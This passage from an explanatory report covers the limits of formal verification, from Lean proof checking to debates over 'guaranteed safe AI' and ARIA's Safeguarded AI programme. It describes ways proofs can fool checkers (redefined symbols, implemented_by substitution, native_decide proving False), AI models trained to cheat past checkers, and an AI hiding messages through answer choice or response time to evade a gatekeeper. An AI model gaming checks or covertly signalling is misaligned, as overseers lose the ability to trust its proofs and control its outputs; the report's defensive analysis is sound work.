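*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), an account of a large AI formalisation in Lean, shows how such gaps arise in practice. One change introduced a placeholder on which a main theorem then depended. The team removed it, turned the unproved claim into an explicit hypothesis of the theorem, and made every build check the axioms against an approved list. A later change loosened the approved list itself, and another audit caught this fourteen minutes later. The axiom check doesn't detect explicit hypotheses,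 though. A theorem that begins "if every refund request is honest" can pass it, so the reader also has to read the theorem's statement.

### Comparing a proof with the approved statement

Even the displayed theorem can be misleading. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) redefined the symbol + for natural numbers as multiplication and then proved "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel correctly accepted the proof, since 1 × 0 is 0, and the ordinary tools, including the list of axioms, showed no problem.

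The tool Comparator closes this gap. For the refund cap, the shop would write a challenge file with its own definitions of `Refund`, `total` and `approve` and the statement of `cap_holds`, with `sorry` as the proof. The supplier, perhaps an AI model, submits a second file with a real proof. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox, because compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code, and exports the result as plain data. It then checks three things:

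- Every definition behind the statement is the same in both files.
- The proof uses only the axioms that the shop permits.
- Lean's kernel, and nanoda if the user asks for it, accepts the proof.

A supplier who proved the cap by redefining `total` to return 0 would fail the first check. The comparison is weaker when the challenge lets the supplier write a definition. If the supplier may also write `approve`, a version that refuses every refund will pass, so Reservoir's *Comparator* calls for an additional check, possibly by a person, in such cases. The tool's result also depends on the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware working correctly, and on the challenge file containing the statement its author meant.

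This procedure had its largest test so far in November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled, the main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and nanoda accepted the whole proof in under half an hour. The files compiled under Lean 4.33.1, which lacks the September fixes, so the official kernel's approval alone would not have been enough. Con-leche also accepted the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result a day after its release. People had to judge only the statement, which was already in Mathlib and had been vetted by experts.

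### From the proof to the running program

`cap_holds` is a theorem about the definition of `approve`. The shop runs machine code, which Lean's compiler and then a C compiler produce from that definition. Lean also lets a programmer substitute a faster function, and it doesn't check that the two agree:

```lean
def payAll (_ : Nat) (rs : List Refund) : List Refund := rs

@[implemented_by payAll]
def approve (budget : Nat) : List Refund → List Refund
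  -- same definition as before
```

The proof of `cap_holds` still compiles, and its list of axioms doesn't change. But the running program now pays all three of the earlier requests, for 120, 450 and 300, a total of 870 on a budget of 500.

The substitution can also make the logic inconsistent. Lean's `native_decide` tactic runs compiled code and accepts the result as proved. Here it would prove that the total is 870, which contradicts the proof in `cap_holds` that the total is at most 500. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) confirms that such substitutions, and bugs in the compiler, have produced proofs of `False`. A proof's list of axioms shows whether it used this tactic, so a cautious reader can reject the proof.

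Verified compilers reduce how much of the compilation process must be trusted. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a Rocq proof that the machine code behaves as the C program does, and *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents ported it to Lean in six weeks. But Lean's own translation into C must still be trusted.

### Code that nobody proved

Lean depends on unproved code. Its kernel can use GMP, a C library for large numbers, and since September Lean has required a version of GMP that fixes bugs that could make Lean accept false results. A fault in a low-level function for cutting strings let a tiny, meaningless "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem get the editor's check marks. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the kernel was not at fault and that the problem affected every stable Lean version up to 4.33.1.

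In deployed systems, bugs have often appeared where proved code meets unproved code. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer that connects the proved code to files and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Many were serious, causing servers to crash or give clients wrong results. The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. A toolkit for testing the remaining parts could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

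The shop's equivalent of that layer is the code that sends each approved refund to the bank. If that code repeats a request after a timeout, a customer may get a $40 refund twice, though `approve` counted it once. The GPU programs that run a neural network belong to the same category.

Finally, a memory error that flips one bit can turn 40 into 168. Re-checking a proof on other machines guards against this, and dozens of people who compiled the Riemann proof got the same exported file. But re-checking doesn't protect the shop's server, which needs error-correcting memory or a second computer that repeats the calculation.

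### What AI-written proofs change

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attacks. This is a precaution, as Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

*can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two formal-methods specialists on whether, within a year, a flawed AI proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Max bets that one will, because training rewards models for getting past the checker, and such training often leads to cheating. Thomas also expects cheating and further bugs, but thinks exploits are easy to spot when inspected from several angles. For example, printing the malformed data type in the Collatz proof as source code and recompiling it gives an error at once.

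The risk from kernels now seems manageable to me, but only if users check proofs diligently. Running an unreviewed proof through several current checkers, including a verified one, leaves little room for a false theorem, but a single outdated checker is no longer adequate.

Statements are the weaker point, and the risk of error grows with the number of definitions they depend on. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but a company's agent software has hundreds of its own definitions. If a model writes those too, Comparator has no trusted version to check them against until a person has read them.

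### Reading a claim of "formally verified"

*A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta, 2026) holds that such a claim requires actual output from the checker. *Revisiting Soundness for Occurrence Typing, Semantically* (2026), a paper about a type system, gives readers more than that. It names the Lean version and the three standard axioms, uses no outside libraries, and discloses that Claude Fable 5 wrote the first version of the roughly 3,600 lines. It also reports a comparison of the Lean definitions and theorems with those in the paper, and describes the one notable difference.

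If the shop advertises a "formally verified refund agent", a customer's lawyer or an auditor could ask for:

- the theorem, its hypotheses and every definition it uses, which here fit on a page;
- the list of axioms;
- the checkers that accepted the proof, with their versions;
- every function that replaces a proved one when the program runs;
- the code between `approve` and the bank, and how many copies of the agent use it.

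The last answer would reveal whether two copies are running, each with its own $500 budget.

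## Whether a proved statement holds of the world

Even if every item in the trusted base is correct, the shop can still pay a refund for an intact lamp, because `cap_holds` doesn't mention lamps. More ambitious proposals for provably safe AI need theorems about things outside the computer, such as DNA synthesisers, power grids and the people who read a chatbot's answers.

### The argument and its premises

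Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They propose secure hardware, called a provable contract, that lets a device act only after checking that the action meets a formal specification. In their example, terrorists use AI to design and make a virus and spread it with drones. Checks in the design software, the chips that run it, the DNA synthesiser and the drones could each stop the attack. People would keep control of the specifications, as in Tegmark's later talk.

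Dalrymple and colleagues' 2024 paper generalised such proposals under the name "guaranteed safe AI". The conclusion that a system won't cause a specified harm needs four premises:

- A good enough world model exists.
- People can state the harm formally.
- Someone, or some AI system, can find the proof.
- The system acts only in ways that the proof covers.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building the three components by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

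| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | a trained black-box simulator (1) | causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | a model proved to be a sound abstraction of physics (4), or a specification that holds in every possible world (5) |
| Specification (0 to 7) | a rule in English that a black-box AI interprets (2) | hand-written conditions for limited properties (3) | everything people might want, in every context (7) |
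| Verifier (0 to 10) | improvised tests (1) | automated search for inputs that cause failures (4) | a sound bound on the probability of failure (9), with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

The proof that the car stays on the road has a verifier at about level 9, but its world model and specification are both closest to level 3. People can audit the few lines about wind and position, but nobody has derived them from physics.

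Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement has a proof if it holds in every possible world that fits the axioms. They infer that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is right in principle for a computer whose design is fully known, although the proof might be too long to write down. The inference doesn't carry over when the axioms describe a machine's surroundings only partly, because the axioms may allow a violation that an attacker can't cause. For example, if the axioms don't mention rain, nobody can prove that an open tank never overflows, even though an attacker can't make it rain.

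### How exact a world model has to be

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, expects no strong guarantees soon against the AI threats that matter most. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover. Engineers used a formal tool to check its landing software, but the check covered only bugs in the program, not the landing itself or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Even if proofs removed all of the software risk, the failure rate would fall only from about 50% to 40%.

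Dickson considers biology much harder. In 2022, researchers simulated a deliberately minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data about its starting state. A Google team needed 1,400 terabytes to map a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 billion terabytes. Modelling society is harder still. To predict whether a chatbot's answer will misinform people, developers would have to know whose minds to model and whether the user will post the answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger.

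Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, answers such objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model can be correct without being exact, for example if it states only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Such a model, called a sound over-approximation, allows everything that can really happen and possibly more, and it doesn't need complete data about the starting state.

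The tank with an inexact sensor has a model of this kind. If the reading can be wrong by up to e units, the controller must check that `reading + inflow ≤ 10 − e`. If e is 3, it can fill the tank until the reading is 7. If e is 10, the theorem still holds but the valve can never open. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who turned down an offer to co-author the 2024 paper, doubts that anyone can find over-approximations tight enough to be useful in realistic cases.

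The dispute over DNA is about how much the model has to include. Ammann proposes to check every protein of a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone, so there is no need to simulate a whole body. She acknowledges that the method would reject some useful gene therapies and that her wider plan for biosecurity is beyond current capabilities. Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proofs about biological harm would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann's specification is also too narrow, because a bacterium that produces a toxin can kill without entering a human cell.

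Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's post, avoids the biology altogether. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesiser would refuse all others. In Lean:

```lean
def synthesise (approved : List String) (seq : String) :
    Option { s : String // s ∈ approved } :=
  if ok : seq ∈ approved then some ⟨seq, ok⟩ else none
```

The guarantee is easy to prove, but it depends on the board having judged every sequence on the list correctly. It is also weaker than the guarantees in the original proposals. In the 2023 paper, AI design software would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans, and the DNA example in the 2024 paper requires a model of how molecular structures cause disease. Dickson's objection is strong against those proposals but doesn't affect the list.

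Ammann largely concedes the point about society. She considers formal guarantees unpromising for chatbots but suited to fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains. For systems that involve people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. The guarantee that the seller never ships before a valid payment message works this way. The method fails for persuasion because a model that allows a reader to do anything after reading an answer can't rule out harm from any answer.

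Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But its model might be a black box that nobody can audit. Attacking is also easier than proving safety, because an attacker needs to find only one harmful plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover all of them.

### Design rules and attackers

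Engineers rarely work from the physics of individual atoms. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of research projects, *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), Omohundro notes that engineers already use fairly formal rules that have some grounding in physics. Chip designers, for instance, follow rules that make a chip very likely to behave as intended. Proofs could start from such rules.

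Attackers can work below the level that the rules describe. Omohundro's example is someone who tampers with the manufacture of steel beams, so that an engineer's model of their strength no longer applies. Computers already face a similar attack, Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of a memory chip in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows. This violates the usual assumption in software proofs that memory keeps what a program stored. Omohundro concludes that formal models must also include ways in which their own assumptions can fail. Ammann limits her claim to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles.

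### Stating the harm

A formal definition of harm can fail even if the world model is accurate. Dickson points out that an authentic photo can mislead people when someone shows it out of context, so a rule against false images would not cover this case.

Ammann replies that engineers don't need a complete definition of safety. They can specify which states a particular system must avoid, or only require that a simple backup controller can always take over in time. Suppose the tank's valve takes a minute to close, and up to 2 more units flow in meanwhile. The backup can then prevent an overflow from any level up to 8. At a level of 6, an untrusted neural controller may add 2 units but not 3. A level of 9 would still fit in the tank, but the water could reach 11 before the valve closed.

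This works when the danger can be measured by a number, such as a water level. For a chatbot, nobody has defined the states from which a backup can still recover.

People also discover errors in the specification and errors in the world model in different ways. If a gust shifts the wind by 2, the car's sensors report a position that the model rules out. Ammann therefore recommends a run-time monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a safer mode when they disagree. But when the shop refunds an intact lamp, every observation agrees with the model, because the error is in the specification, which omits the lamp's condition. Likewise, a monitor would not have revealed that the backward-induction theorem was about the wrong quantity. Brede and Botta discovered this through a question about what the formula meant.

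Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitoring but argues that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This is a fair objection to the word "guarantee", but the monitor is still useful because it tests the proof's assumptions.

### Finding the proof

The premise that someone can find the proof is now much easier to defend. Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote in July 2024 that many researchers expected that in about two years AI would prove theorems as well as people with PhDs. By November 2026, Claude had found a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland's verification files record that the proof compiled in full and passed an independent checker.

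Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but argued that modelling and specification would remain the bottleneck, because an AI at the level of a human expert would only add to the millions of hours experts had already spent on them. That reasoning now looks too pessimistic, because AI has since gone well beyond expert level in mathematics. There is less evidence that AI can do the modelling. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed safety certificates for 105 systems, but people had already supplied the equations.

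### Keeping the system within the proof

Hatfield-Dodds also objected that the weights of large models are too complicated to reason about. Ammann and Omohundro mostly agree, but their designs don't require reasoning about the weights. The untrusted model submits an action or a program with a proof, and a small trusted checker, called a gatekeeper, blocks anything whose proof fails. The gatekeeper also blocks useful actions and programs that nobody can prove safe, so critics expect such systems to be uncompetitive wherever good specifications are missing.

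A clever system might also hide messages in outputs that pass the check, for example in its choice among several correct answers. Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter noted that it could still send information through its response time. Most practical tasks have many acceptable answers, so Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

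A physical machine may also differ from the one described in the proof. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily confirm that every wire in a DNA synthesiser matches the design, or that the maker added no back door. The user of a chatbot on a remote server can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann suggests using cryptography, together with tamper-resistant hardware, to tie a proof to a particular system. She accepts that people would then have to trust that hardware.

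### Probabilities when the model may be wrong

Dickson reads the advocates as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the 2024 paper allows the specification to include probabilities of harm. A proof could show, for example, that the chance of a part overheating is at most 1%.

That figure still holds only within the model. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for a faulty model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system with a proof for n steps is safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. Take a controller that makes one decision per second, with an ε of one in a million:

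| Running time | Steps | Probability of safety is at least |
|---|---|---|
| one hour | 3,600 | 99.6% |
| one day | 86,400 | 91.7% |
| one week | 604,800 | 54.6% |
| one year | 31.5 million | practically 0 |

The real probability may be much higher, since many errors in a model do no damage. Ammann recommends proofs that cover short periods and that engineers renew before each redeployment. Renewal alone doesn't improve the figure for a year, because multiplying the daily 91.7% over 365 days gives the same result. Renewal helps if it also catches errors in the model before they cause harm.

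The value of ε has to be estimated. Three million test steps without a discrepancy would justify about 95% confidence that ε is below one in a million, but only if later conditions resemble those of the test. This is the same kind of evidence as a million miles of safe driving, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider insufficient on its own. An intelligent adversary makes discrepancies more likely by steering the system towards cases where the model is wrong.

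Proving a lower chance of failure within a model can't compensate for the chance that the model is wrong. If a proof limits the chance of failure within the model to one in a billion, and the model has a 1% chance of being wrong, the overall limit is about 1%. Lowering the proved limit to one in a trillion would barely change that.

In reply to Omohundro's *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), Jobst Heitzig asked what a guarantee about an imperfect model actually guarantees. Heitzig also doubted that probabilities suit human behaviour or unique events such as existential catastrophes, and suggested reasoning from the worst case. Suppose engineers know only that a valve's chance of jamming lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. A worst-case bound uses one in a thousand. This accounts for uncertainty about the probability, but not for a cause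 that the model leaves out, such as rain in the open tank.

A stated bound is still useful. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a regulator can compare it with the level of risk society accepts and challenge each assumption behind it.

### The bet on an unpickable lock

One of Goldhaber and Omohundro's proposed projects is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called it a compact test of the whole approach and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. Omohundro declined to bet, and Goldhaber appears to have accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. The terms are:

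| Date | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| end of 2026 | no formally verified design, no proof that rules out mechanical picking, or fewer than three matching locks | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| end of 2027 | experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock, and all have failed | Goldhaber wins |
| end of 2027 | someone has picked the lock | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| end of 2027 | nobody has made a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks | each gives half their stake to charity |

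The design must allow at least a thousand different secure keys, and the lock-pickers must be able to study it in advance. The team that runs the forum LessWrong settles disputes.

A proof that the lock can't be picked needs the same premises as a proof that an AI system is safe, but in a much simpler setting. The world model would cover the lock's moving parts and how precisely a factory can make them. The specification has to define picking, which a commenter suspected would be a large part of the work. The definition might have to cover an electronic key that adjusts its shape in response to pressure. The physical locks must then match the design in the proof.

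Omohundro suggests physically separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it. In ordinary locks the two work together, so a lock-picker can feel when a single pin is in the right position. If a lock has six pins with ten possible heights each, testing one pin at a time takes at most 60 attempts, compared with up to a million without that feedback. A proof of such a design would have to show that no movement, sound or force on the outside depends on the correct key.

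In the discussion's latest update, the person betting on the lock hadn't conceded but put the chance of success below 10%, because no relevant physical project had started in the previous six months. If nobody presents three verified locks by 31 December 2026, Hatfield-Dodds wins without anyone testing a lock. That would be evidence that little effort has gone into physical proofs, but not that an unpickable lock is impossible.

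### ARIA's change of plan

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

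In May 2026, the programme's director, Ammann, set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million that it had reserved for training AI models into tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It is due to end in late 2027.

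The tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together. The modelling language is meant to handle uncertainty both with and without known probabilities. Applications start with cybersecurity, where the world model mostly describes computers, so it is easier to get right than a model of a human body. An earlier American programme showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with a crew.

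Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be valuable but doesn't regard it as an AI safety agenda. Ammann argues that secure infrastructure limits the damage that hostile people or AI systems can do. That benefit doesn't depend on a general definition of harm.

The new plan takes up several of the critics' points. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to audit these, such as software that shows them edge cases and hidden assumptions. The plan also treats Dickson's question of whether a proof applies to a given machine as an open problem.

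Ammann suggests that in fields such as climate science and epidemiology, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof of consistency could show that all parts of an epidemic model use the same population figures, but the infection rate would still have to come from data.
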